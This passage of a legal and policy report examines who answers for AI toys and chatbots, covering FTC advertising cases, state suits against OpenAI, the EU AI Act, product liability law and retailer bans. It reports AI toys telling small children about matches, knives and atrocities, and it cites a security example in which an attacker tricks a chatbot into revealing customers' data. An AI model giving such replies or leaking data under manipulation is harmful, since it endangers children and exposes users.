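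Workado took its accuracy figure from the students' published results on academic text. The same results showed that the model did much worse on other writing. Its best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI text was 74.5%, and it recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written text. Workado had not itself tested the tool on the kind of writing its customers submitted.

The FTC confused these figures in its own announcement, which reported the share of AI-written texts the tool caught, 53%, as its accuracy on general text. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the tool's accuracy would have been about 75%, because it would have caught about 27 of every 50 AI texts and cleared about 48 of every 50 human ones. A toy maker could cause the same confusion by advertising its filter as "95% accurate" without stating whether it catches 95% of bad replies or sorts 95%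 of all replies correctly.

The final order in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, dated August 21, 2025, bars the company from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it has reliable evidence. The evidence must be sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness" every time Workado makes or repeats a claim. Workado must keep its test data and its reasons for thinking the data suits the product's expected uses. It must also keep any evidence that casts doubt on its claims, including customer complaints. It had to email its subscribers about the case, but it paid nothing and neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

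A toy maker isn't bound by that order, but it would be wise to keep the same records. The requirement for timely evidence matters most, because a test of an old model is poor support for an ad still running after the model has changed.

The FTC has brought or settled several other cases over AI claims since early 2025. The table draws on Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026), DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026), and reporting by the business news site CFO Dive.

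| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| accessiBe | Its AI tool could make a website meet accessibility guidelines | The tool couldn't do what the company claimed | $1 million settlement, April 2025 |
| Click Profit | Advanced AI would earn customers passive income | The claims about AI and earnings were false | Judgments of more than $20 million, August 2025 |
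| Growth Cave | Its software would "automate nearly 100%" of running an online course business | Users had to upload ads, set appointments and enter messages themselves | Ban on misrepresenting what AI will do for a product, January 2026 |
| Air AI | Its AI could replace customer service staff, and buyers would earn back tens of thousands of dollars in 30 days, with a refund guarantee | The claims about growth, earnings and refunds were deceptive | Ban on selling business opportunities; $18 million judgment, of which the defendants pay $50,000, 2026 |

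These cases were about accuracy, earnings and labor saved. None tested a promise that a chatbot would speak safely to a child, but the legal question would be the same. Air AI's case also shows that the same rules apply to a promised remedy, so a toy maker that advertises refunds for unsafe replies has to pay them.

### Relying on the supplier's word

Workado's case suggests that a deployer can rely on its supplier's evidence if that evidence fits the product and the claim. Workado's evidence was genuine, and the students had published it honestly, but it described how the model handled a different kind of text.

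Suppose a toy maker buys a microphone switch for a talking bear, and the switch's manufacturer has shown that it cuts the power. The switch will work the same way inside the bear, so the toy maker can rely on that evidence after checking a few finished bears. A language model, however, behaves differently in each product. If the provider tested the model with adults typing single questions, the results only weakly support a claim about a four-year-old talking for half an hour to a bear with its own system prompt, memory and filters. If the provider simply tells its customers that the model is safe, it has given the toy maker no evidence.

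Frankfurt Kurnit warns that "we didn't expect it to say that" is unlikely to be an effective defense for the toy maker, because generative AI's tendency to drift into harmful content is well known.

### The policy turn since July 2025

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its investigations and past orders, and to seek to change or set aside any orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, which had banned the company from offering a service that writes reviews. Skadden notes that the FTC did this on its own initiative, which it seems to have done only once or twice before in two decades.

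When the FTC set aside the Rytr order, it reasoned that the original complaint hadn't described a violation of Section 5. It said that nearly all tools have both legal and illegal uses, and objected to treating a tool as illegal because someone might use it for fraud. In the same decision, it promised to keep pursuing companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI". A toy maker that advertises safe conversation is making a claim about capability, so the new policy gives it little protection. Growth Cave and Air AI both settled after that decision.

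The FTC can also act against unfair practices under Section 5, though it may be less willing to use this power. A practice can be unfair, even without a false claim, if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Starek gave the example of a company that put free razor blades, without protective packaging, in newspapers delivered to homes, where children could find them. A toy that directs small children to knives might meet the same test. The set-aside of the Rytr order doesn't rule this out, because that case depended on what Rytr's users might do, while the toy itself would create the danger.

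The FTC has a historical reason for caution, though. According to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), the agency proposed limiting TV ads for sugary foods during children's programs in 1978, and Congress responded by curbing its powers. Congress still bars the FTC from using unfairness as the ground for general rules on children's advertising, according to Starek's account of the 1980 law. The FTC also declined a request to call Workado's conduct unfair, and instead treated it as deceptive.

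In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy about AI systems that answer questions (PYMNTS, *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots*, 2026). Under the proposal, a developer probably deceives people if it steers a model's answers toward goals that users don't expect and doesn't clearly disclose it. Keith Fentonmiller, writing in Techdirt, objects that the FTC hasn't identified a single deceived consumer and that the First Amendment protects developers' choices about how to steer answers.

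Toy makers have to control what the model says to children, because an accurate answer about a massacre is unsuitable for a three-year-old. Parents presumably expect this, so the proposal shouldn't discourage toy makers from adding safeguards. A careful company could tell parents which subjects it instructs the model to avoid.

### The companion chatbot study

In September 2025, the FTC opened a study of companion chatbots under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it conduct broad studies of an industry (Alston & Bird, 2025). Companies that receive a 6(b) order must answer it, but the order doesn't accuse them of wrongdoing.

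The FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, according to the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Probes AI Companion Chatbots For Risks To Minors* (2025). It asked how they test for harm to children before and after release, how they develop and approve characters, and how they make money from user engagement. It also asked what they tell users about risks and intended ages, and how they enforce their own rules.

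No toy maker was on the list, although OpenAI and Alphabet's Google supply models that toy makers use. The answers could still be useful for toys because they might show how much testing large companies consider normal. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published a report from the study.

The FTC has since opened a wider inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The agency confirmed on September 30, 2026 that the investigation, which began over the summer, was under way, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

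As of early December 2026, the FTC was not known to have announced a case over an AI toy maker's claims about safe conversation. Its action against Apitor concerned children's data. In March, the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) published a request from senators for an investigation of toy makers' claims. An investigation may be under way, since the FTC rarely discloses inquiries into advertisers' evidence before it finishes them. But toy makers do not yet have a decision that shows how much evidence they need to call a toy "safe".

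### State lawsuits

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection laws, as Texas did against Pieces Technologies. On October 14, 2026, eight of them announced lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states filed separately but coordinated their suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. Arizona accuses OpenAI of deceiving residents about ChatGPT's safety (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*).

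More states sued OpenAI in November. California's suit also alleges deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026), and Oregon's concerns child safety (Campbell, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, 2026).

These suits are at an early stage, and they concern OpenAI's own chatbot rather than products built on its models. But a toy maker that tells parents its bear is safe because it runs on an OpenAI model is relying on a safety record that at least two states are disputing in court.

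States have also acted on companion chatbots. Several began investigating Character.AI after a 2024 lawsuit alleged that its chatbots had contributed to a child's suicide. They found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026). By October 2026 the company behind Character.AI was in bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general asked for protections for children and consumers in any sale of its business.

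Character.AI had voluntarily restricted what minors could do on its service, but the attorneys general warned that a buyer could reverse those limits. A buyer could likewise drop a toy company's promise to retest after every model change. A company that makes such a promise should say what will happen to the promise if the business is sold or closes.

No state is known to have sued a company over what its AI toy says.

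### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading claims and omissions in much the same way as Section 5. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide, without going to court, that a company misled consumers and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In the United States, by contrast, the FTC usually seeks civil penalties only after a company breaks an existing order. In 1996, for example, a toy maker already under an FTC order paid $280,000 for misrepresenting how easily children could use its paint sprayer.

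British advertisers must also hold documentary evidence for factual claims before they publish them, under a code that the Advertising Standards Authority administers. The authority can't fine advertisers, but it publishes rulings against them and tells them to change or withdraw misleading ads.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 sets similar rules for its member states, whose own authorities enforce them. An authority or court can require a company to prove a factual claim and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the company doesn't. The directive allows obvious exaggeration, as American law does, and gives extra protection to groups vulnerable because of their age or credulity. A toy maker that can't support the claim "guaranteed safe" in the United States would have the same trouble in Britain or Germany.

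### Whether existing law is enough

Existing law already covers the boldest claims, so challenging "No unsafe conversations" as unsubstantiated doesn't require a new statute. Fentonmiller opposes the FTC's July 2026 proposal but approves of the agency's ordinary false advertising cases against DoNotPay and Workado. New laws also have drawbacks. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns of a patchwork that would be hard to comply with and do little to protect children. Ambrose favors transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms over blanket bans.

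Critics who want more than that can point to how slowly the law works. Workado began making claims about its detector in November 2022, and the final order came in August 2025. A child given an AI toy at age three would be nearly six after the same delay. The penalties can also be small. The FTC says Air AI took about $19 million from its customers. Its operators will pay back $50,000, about a quarter of 1% of that amount.

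Deception law also mainly covers what a company says about its toy. A company could delete the word "safe" from its website and keep selling the same toy, and the FTC would then have to argue that the company made an implied claim or acted unfairly. Consumer advocates who want states to ban AI toys have a similar concern. "We cannot rely on corporations to make decisions on the safety of products" for children, one of them says in Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026).

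Market pressure doesn't make up for slow enforcement. The FTC is more reluctant to sue over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because a company that lies about them loses repeat customers. That deterrent is weaker for a $99 talking bear, because parents may buy only one and can't judge its safety without listening to hundreds of hours of conversation.

As critics point out, a lawsuit over a toy's bad reply comes too late for the first children who hear it, but the FTC can act sooner. It can write privately to any toy maker that advertises safe conversation and ask for the evidence the company had when the ad first ran. If the company had none, it has already broken the law, even if its toy has never said anything wrong.

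## How the law divides responsibility between provider and deployer

If an AI toy's reply hurts a child, both the company that sold the toy and the company that trained the model may have to compensate the family. Courts have decided very few such cases, and most of the rules come from older disputes over things like car seats and drug labels, or from European laws that are only now taking effect.

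### The cloud customer's checklist

Cloud providers have long listed which duties are theirs and which are the customer's. Microsoft tells its cloud customers that a company with its own data center is responsible for everything in it, and that some of those duties pass to Microsoft when the company moves to the cloud. For example, Microsoft must protect the building and the disks in it from theft, while the customer must control which employees can log in and remove their access when they leave.

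Microsoft's shared responsibility model for AI has three layers: the platform, which includes the model; the application built on it; and how people use the application. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for securing it. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, goes further, calling for exactly one accountable party for each component.

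In CoSAI's example, an attacker tricks a company's chatbot into revealing customers' personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's weakness to such tricks and for documenting it. The cloud host is responsible for keeping its customers' systems apart, and the application's developer is responsible for checking inputs and limiting what the chatbot can reach. The company using the chatbot is responsible for classifying its data and having a plan for incidents. CoSAI warns that without this division of responsibility, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud host blames the customer, and the developers blame the model.

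This division works well for much of an AI toy. For example, Bondu left its console open to anyone with a Google account, and that was Bondu's failure regardless of which model its toys used.

Dividing responsibility between provider and deployer works badly when the model says the wrong thing. Suppose a toy bear's system prompt tells the model to refer questions about cleaning products to a grown-up, and the bear tells a child where to find bleach. The toy maker will say that the model disobeyed, and the provider will say that the prompt was vague and the toy had no filter. They may both be right. After a security breach, a server's log can show whose password the intruder used, but the toy maker can't inspect a third-party model to find out why it ignored an instruction. Microsoft says it shares responsibility with customers of its Azure AI platform for the model's design, tuning and integration.

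Companies can still use a list like this to see what each of them should do before anything goes wrong. But it binds only the companies that agree to it, so it does not bind the child's family, who never agreed to it.

### An airline answers for its chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that travelers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare, but Air Canada refused. Another page of its website, which the chatbot had linked to, ruled out claims after the trip.

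In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a misleading statement by the airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

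Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used, and the tribunal didn't need to know who had built it to hold the airline liable. The correct information elsewhere on the site didn't help the airline either, because customers have no reason to check one page against another. A toy maker whose bear wrongly tells a mother she can cancel her subscription for a full refund would be in much the same position.

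The tribunal required Air Canada only to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, not to ensure it was right every time. The decision mentions no evidence of testing, and a company with good test records might have done better. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms it relied on, so the case doesn't show whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline.

The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and it concerned an adult who lost money. A child who burns herself would need a different kind of claim. Parents usually can't sue the model's provider for breach of contract, because their contract is with the shop or toy maker that sold them the product.

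### When a model counts as a component

American product liability law already deals with companies that make only part of a product. A component maker can be liable if the part itself is defective and causes harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participates in building the part into the product, and the combination makes the product defective and causes harm.

Megan Garcia used this doctrine against Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had talked for months with characters on Character.AI before he died by suicide in February 2024. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including those against Google. At that early stage, the court had to assume her allegations were true.

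Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the model behind Character.AI, and had supplied specialized computing power that the product could not have existed without. The court found these allegations enough to support a claim against Google as a component maker. It said they would not have been enough if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had published. The court also contrasted the allegations with an older case, in which a supplier had designed car seats together with the carmaker but still hadn't participated substantially.

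The court allowed a second claim, that Google had aided and abetted wrongdoing. This claim required Garcia to allege that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. Research by Google's staff into the dangers of its earlier model, LaMDA, could show that knowledge. Google had also tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs, whereas offering every customer the same routine service wouldn't count as substantial help.

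Character Technologies argued that product liability didn't apply because its app was a service. The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks and characters with human mannerisms, but not for claims about ideas or expressions. If a toy gives a three-year-old directions to the knife drawer, the family would therefore do better to sue over the design that let the child hear them than over the directions themselves, which are information. Kumma, for instance, had no age setting when PIRG first tested it.

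In January 2026, before any jury had weighed the evidence, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle this case and others, on undisclosed terms and with no admission of liability in the filings (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

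Character.AI is also a poor example of a company that uses a third-party model. Its founders developed LaMDA at Google, left to start the company, and returned in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed their technology. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the app as developed inside Google, spun out, and then partly brought back. Google disputes this, telling Law360 in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* that the two companies are entirely separate and that it had no role in making or running any part of the app.

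A toy maker that opens an account with an email address and a credit card has no such history with its provider. Its customers would probably have to show that the model itself was defective. The provider would reply that a model that tells people where matches are usually kept is working properly, just as using a bolt in a machine that needs a stronger one doesn't make the bolt defective. That reply is weaker if the model ignored clear instructions that it was talking to a three-year-old.

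Awkwardly, the rules on participation and knowledge also mean that a provider that asks what its customers are making, and helps them make it safely, gives a future plaintiff more to use against it than one that asks nothing.

### What the AI Act asks of each company

The EU's AI Act calls any company that markets an AI system under its own name a "provider", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*. A toy maker is therefore usually a provider under the Act, even when it rents its model. The Act's "deployer" is an organization that uses the finished system, such as a nursery with a talking bear. Other laws use different names for the same two companies.

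| Law | The company that trained the model | The company that sells the bear |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Provider of an AI system |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Maker of a component | Manufacturer |
| US product liability | Possibly a component maker | Manufacturer |
| California's SB 243 | Outside the law, unless it runs a companion chatbot itself | Operator, if the bear counts as a companion chatbot |

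The Act regulates the model and the product separately. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, describes a model as a building block that becomes part of an AI system once someone adds the other components. PPC Land explains that the company that trained the model keeps the duties for the model, and the company that builds on it takes on those for the system.

Model providers must keep technical documentation up to date for the companies that build on their models, PPC Land reports. The documentation has to help those companies understand what the model can and can't do. A toy maker could use it to check how well the safeguards hold up in long conversations, though documentation for a general-purpose model is unlikely to cover use by four-year-olds.

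A toy maker that adjusts a model rarely becomes a model provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that happens only if the adjustment uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. KIDLlama, a version of Llama 3.1 that Arif and colleagues tuned for children, would fall far below that threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. If KIDLlama's 22,097 training answers averaged 300 tokens and the training went through them three times, the tuning used about 20 million tokens, or little more than a millionth as many.

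The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. The AI in a toy is high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to assess the toy and the AI is either a safety component or the toy itself. In July 2026 the EU narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the term now excludes AI that only assists users or adds convenience, but still includes AI whose failure would endanger health or safety. A toy maker could argue that its bear's conversation is entertainment, but a parent could reply that teaching a child to light matches is a failure that endangers safety.

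If the system is high-risk, most of the duties fall on the company whose name is on it. A company can also take on a provider's duties by rebranding someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifying it, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*. Its suppliers must cooperate with it. But CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a study from a Brussels think tank, points out that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. One example is a white-label bear with one company's prompt, another's model and a third's brand.

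The amendment postponed the high-risk duties for AI in products such as toys to August 2, 2028, and those for listed uses, such as hiring, to December 2, 2027. The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI kept its original date of August 2, 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

The amendment also divides supervision between the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office alone now supervises systems whose maker also developed the model, such as ChatGPT. A toy bear that another company builds on OpenAI's model doesn't qualify, so national authorities supervise the bear while the AI Office supervises the model. If a failure arises only from the combination of the two, neither regulator supervises everything that caused it.

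### Europe's new product liability law

Regulators can fine companies under the AI Act, but an injured child's family will usually seek compensation under product liability law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and expressly covers software. It applies to products that reach the EU market from December 9, 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction in May 2026 moved the start a day earlier. Talking toy bears that reached European distributors before that date stay under the old law, even if a child hears the first bad reply in January 2027.

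A family has to prove that the product was defective and caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. Damage can include medically recognized psychological harm, such as a child's diagnosed anxiety disorder, but not a child being upset for an evening.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the company presents it and who it is for. If a company advertises a toy for three-year-olds with the slogan "No unsafe conversations", a family that sues can argue that buyers were entitled to expect that. The slogan can therefore cost the company money even if no advertising regulator notices it.

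The toy maker is liable for defects anywhere in the bear, including in parts it bought. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the toy maker authorized the component's use and it made the bear defective. Components include digital services that a product needs in order to work, a description that fits a rented model well. A company that self-hosts an open-weight model may be solely liable, because free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

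Unlike the toy maker, the provider can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the bear's design or from the toy maker's instructions to the provider. Courts will have to decide how this defense applies to a missing filter or a system prompt that didn't mention fire.

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They can't if the defect came from software or a connected service within their control, and control includes consenting to a supplier's updates. A toy maker that accepted a contract allowing the provider to change the model has probably consented. It could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available, but that argument will be hard to make for failures like those PIRG published in 2025.

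The directive also makes it easier to sue over technology that nobody can fully inspect. A court can order a company to hand over evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If a case is so technical that the person suing would have excessive difficulty proving a defect, the court can presume one if they show it was likely, unless the company rebuts the presumption.

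A company can't use its terms of service to take any of this away from the injured person. FoloToy's terms make parents responsible for whatever the AI says in response to their child, but in Europe that clause won't protect the company against a claim under the new rules.

### California's duties on operators

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, places its duties on the user-facing company. It applies to the "operator" of a companion chatbot, meaning whoever makes it available to people in the state. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. It must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable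 steps against sexually explicit material.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law probably covers a talking toy that builds a relationship with a child over many days. A company that uses another company's model still has these duties, but it can meet most of them without controlling every reply, because they require disclosures, reminders and a protocol. It can check a claim such as "our bear suggests a break every three hours."

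Newsom signed 13 more laws on children and technology on September 10, 2026, including a temporary ban on toys with companion chatbots. Another, Adam's Law, limits young users' time on AI platforms, restricts targeted advertising, and requires timely crisis support and reports of threats of suicide and self-harm (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*). It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His family is suing OpenAI, which denies that its product was responsible. Because OpenAI both trained the model and ran the chatbot, the case won't settle how to divide liability between a separate provider and deployer.

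The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, Transformer reported in December 2026 ("The strongest AI bills yet").

### Who should answer

The case for holding the deployer responsible is strong. The deployer decided to sell the bear to three-year-olds, wrote the prompt, chose how much to test and made the promises. The family also knows the company's name. But a small toy company may be unable to pay damages. Apitor couldn't pay a $500,000 penalty, and a serious injury can cost more than that. If providers never pay, they also have less reason to fix weaknesses that only they can fix, or to warn customers about updates.

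A provider can usually pay damages, and one fix to its model can protect children in every toy that uses it. But the provider may not know that a particular toy exists, as OpenAI said of Alilo's bunny. If only providers were liable, a toy maker could skip the filters and leave its supplier to pay for the harm. Cautious providers would probably ban children's products from their APIs, as Google does, and toy makers would turn to open-weight models, whose use no provider monitors.

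If the provider and deployer are both liable to the family, the child's parents don't have to work out which part failed before anyone pays. The two companies, which have the logs, can argue about that afterwards. But they settle that argument under a contract the provider wrote, so joint liability protects families better than it protects small deployers. That seems the right priority, though it would be fairer to deployers if providers couldn't use their contracts to shift losses from faults they knew about or changes they didn't announce.

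The EU's directive comes closest to this. If both companies are liable for the same damage, the family can recover full compensation from either, and the company that pays can seek a share from the other under national law.

### A burned hand in Lyon

Suppose a toy maker starts selling a talking bear in France in January 2027, using another company's AI model. In February, the model's provider updates it without notice. A week later, the bear explains to a five-year-old how to strike a match. She burns her hand and sets fire to the curtains, causing her family €80,000 in losses. The toy maker pays the provider €3,000 a month under a contract like OpenAI's, which limits what the toy maker can recover from the provider to 12 months' fees, or €36,000.

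| What the evidence shows | Who owes the family | What the toy maker probably bears in the end |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt banned talk of matches, and the updated model ignored it | Both companies, each for the full €80,000 | At least €44,000 |
| The prompt never mentioned fire, and the toy had no filter | The toy maker; the provider can blame the bear's design | €80,000 |
| The toy was defective, but nobody can tell which part failed | The toy maker; the provider only if the court also finds the model defective | €80,000 |

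Even when the model is at fault, the toy maker bears more than half the loss. It could bear the whole loss if the family collects from the provider, because the provider may then claim the money back under the toy maker's indemnity. French law might limit such indemnities, but a small company shouldn't count on that.

The toy maker's share of responsibility depends partly on its records. Pendley writes that lawyers in an ordinary product case try to reconstruct the product's condition when it left the manufacturer's control. Here they would have to reconstruct the bear's model version, prompt, filters and conversation as they stood on one afternoon in February. Without logs, the toy maker can't show that the model failed to follow its instructions. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, advises companies that build on models to monitor use and keep audit logs.

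In Florida, the same family would have a harder case. It would have to persuade a court that the bear's design was defective and that the claim wasn't about the information the bear gave. It could demand documents from both companies, but it couldn't rely on the directive's presumptions.

If the toy maker goes bankrupt, the parents in Lyon can still collect the full €80,000 from the provider, but only if the model was defective. If the fault lay in the prompt and the missing filter, the provider owes them nothing. If the toy maker was based outside the EU, they could then claim compensation from the company that imported the bear. If the toy maker was French, they may get only what its insurance covers.

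## Sales bans, retailer approval and toy certification

Whereas compensation reaches a family only after something has gone wrong, governments and shops can keep a toy off sale until somebody has shown that it is safe. They have long done this for choking hazards and toxic paint. In late 2026 they began doing it for what toys say in conversation, although there is no accepted test for that.

### What a safety laboratory checks

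Federal law requires toys sold in the United States to meet ASTM F963, a standard that covers hazards such as sharp edges, flammable fabric, toxic chemicals, magnets and batteries. Many of the tests are simple. To look for choking hazards in a toy for children under three, a laboratory puts each loose piece into a cylinder 1.25 inches wide, roughly the size of a small child's throat. The toy fails if a piece fits entirely inside.

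Britain and the EU rely mainly on the EN 71 standards, with EN 62115 for electric toys. EN 71 and ASTM F963 limit how loud a toy may be but not what it may say. A teddy bear that tells a three-year-old how to light a match can pass every test if its eyes don't come off and its battery doesn't overheat.

The CE mark on European toys also means less than many parents think, because in most cases the manufacturer applies it after checking its own toy against the standards. American law requires an outside laboratory to test the toy, and the manufacturer or importer then issues a certificate. A toy maker can truthfully advertise that "an accredited laboratory tested this bear to ASTM F963." If it shortens that to "safety tested", parents may reasonably assume that the laboratory also tested what the bear says in conversation.

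Amazon already checked the physical safety of toys. On Amazon Seller Forums, a company representative told sellers that "all children's toys will require annual testing". For Europe and Britain, laboratories must send their EN 71 and EN 62115 reports straight to Amazon, according to Topway Shipping's *Amazon's New Toy Compliance Policy*. It puts the usual fee at €80 to €120 per item. Direct delivery makes it harder for a seller to forge a report, and a retailer could also ask laboratories to send it the results of conversation tests. Those tests would cost far more, because paying people to read 3,000 conversations could cost $7,500.

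Some newer rules cover a toy's connection to the internet. Since April 2024, Britain has banned universal default passwords on connected products, including toys, and required manufacturers to state how long they will supply security updates. Since August 2025, the EU has required connected toys to protect personal data. Complying with these rules lets a toy maker say more about its software's security and data protection, but doesn't support any claims about the toy's replies.

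### What a seal covers

The FTC has approved several private programs, including kidSAFE, to certify that companies comply with COPPA. Giella reports that Miko describes its robot as "kidSAFE+ COPPA certified". For that seal, kidSAFE reviews areas such as the privacy policy, parental consent and parents' access to their child's data. kidSAFE's basic seal covers online safety more broadly, including parental controls, complaint handling and whether content suits children.

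A reviewer would need to hold hundreds or thousands of conversations with a talking robot to judge whether its replies suit children. For its seal to cover a toy's replies, a certifier would have to publish how many conversations it held, with which model version, and how many produced unsuitable replies. Without those figures, a toy maker can use the seal to support a claim about privacy but not about what the toy says.

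### Europe adds mental health

Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 will replace the EU's current toy directive on August 1, 2030. It will require makers of connected toys to assess risks to children's mental health (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests*).

That duty could catch replies that an ordinary content filter would miss, such as the Miko 3's remark that it would feel very sad if the tester left. A psychologist might worry about a five-year-old hearing that every evening. But the regulation doesn't set out a test for this, so a careless manufacturer could write a few reassuring paragraphs and call them an assessment. The duty's effect will depend largely on whether Europe's standards bodies write a proper test before 2030.

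The rules may become stricter by accident if nobody writes a standard for conversation by 2030. Under the current directive, a manufacturer may check its own toy only if published standards cover all the relevant hazards. Otherwise an outside body has to examine it. If the new regulation works the same way, talking toys would then probably need an outside examination, which could also bring them under the AI Act's high-risk duties.

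### Three weeks in the shops

American retailers moved much faster than European lawmakers. In November 2026, NBC News tested three of Amazon's top-ranking AI toys, including the Contixo cat that described atrocities. Walmart, Target, Macy's and Amazon removed the cat from their online stores, according to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026). Smile, which makes another of the three, voluntarily withdrew some of its toys.

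When a retailer removes toys one by one, another seller can list the same toy again. Amazon took down a plush bunny that had failed a test by Alliance 4 Children, a British group, but the toy was back after 48 hours under a different seller, according to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026). Amazon then removed the second listing.

On November 23, the coalition of more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of every toy with a built-in generative chatbot that children under 16 were likely to use, Verghese reports. The toys would stay off sale until independent tests had covered psychological and developmental harm as well as physical safety. The coalition also asked for an end to listings that present chatbots to children as friends, and for warnings and refunds for existing owners. It wanted an answer by Christmas.

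On December 2, Amazon announced that brands would need its approval before selling AI toys, and it removed most children's chatbot toys from its US and Canadian sites, including products from Miko, Curio, Ropet, Alilo and GoLabs. Rachel Franz of Fairplay told Giella that a few toys had "slipped through the cracks". AI companions marketed to adults stayed on sale. AI toys apparently also stayed on sale on Amazon's other sites, including the British one, where the coalition had counted nearly 30 in late October.

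eBay followed on December 4 with a ban that applies worldwide. A spokesperson said it covers toys "designed or advertised for children that connect to a companion AI chatbot", according to Faisal (2026), in *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide*. The word "companion" leaves some room for argument. A seller could describe a talking globe as a geography tutor and say that the ban doesn't apply.

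Walmart told Giella that it blocks AI-powered and internet-connected children's toys that don't meet its certification requirements. Its statement didn't describe those requirements. Walmart had been selling the Contixo cat, so either the cat met the requirements, Walmart failed to block it, or Walmart started blocking such toys after it began selling the cat.

### What Amazon's approval lets a seller say

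TechSpot reports that Amazon put AI toys in the same screening tier as fire extinguishers, car tires and life jackets. The table lists the requirements that TechSpot and Constantin describe and the claims each requirement would support.

| Amazon's requirement | What an approved seller could honestly say | What approval doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Content filtering | "Replies pass through a filter" (feature claim) | How many bad replies the filter misses |
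| Parental controls | "You can turn the chat off in the app" (feature claim) | That the replies are suitable when the chat is on |
| A way for parents to review and delete data | "You can read and delete conversations" (feature claim) | That every supplier has deleted its copy |
| Compliance with privacy law, with parental consent where required | "We ask for your consent before collecting data" (process claim) | That the data is secure |
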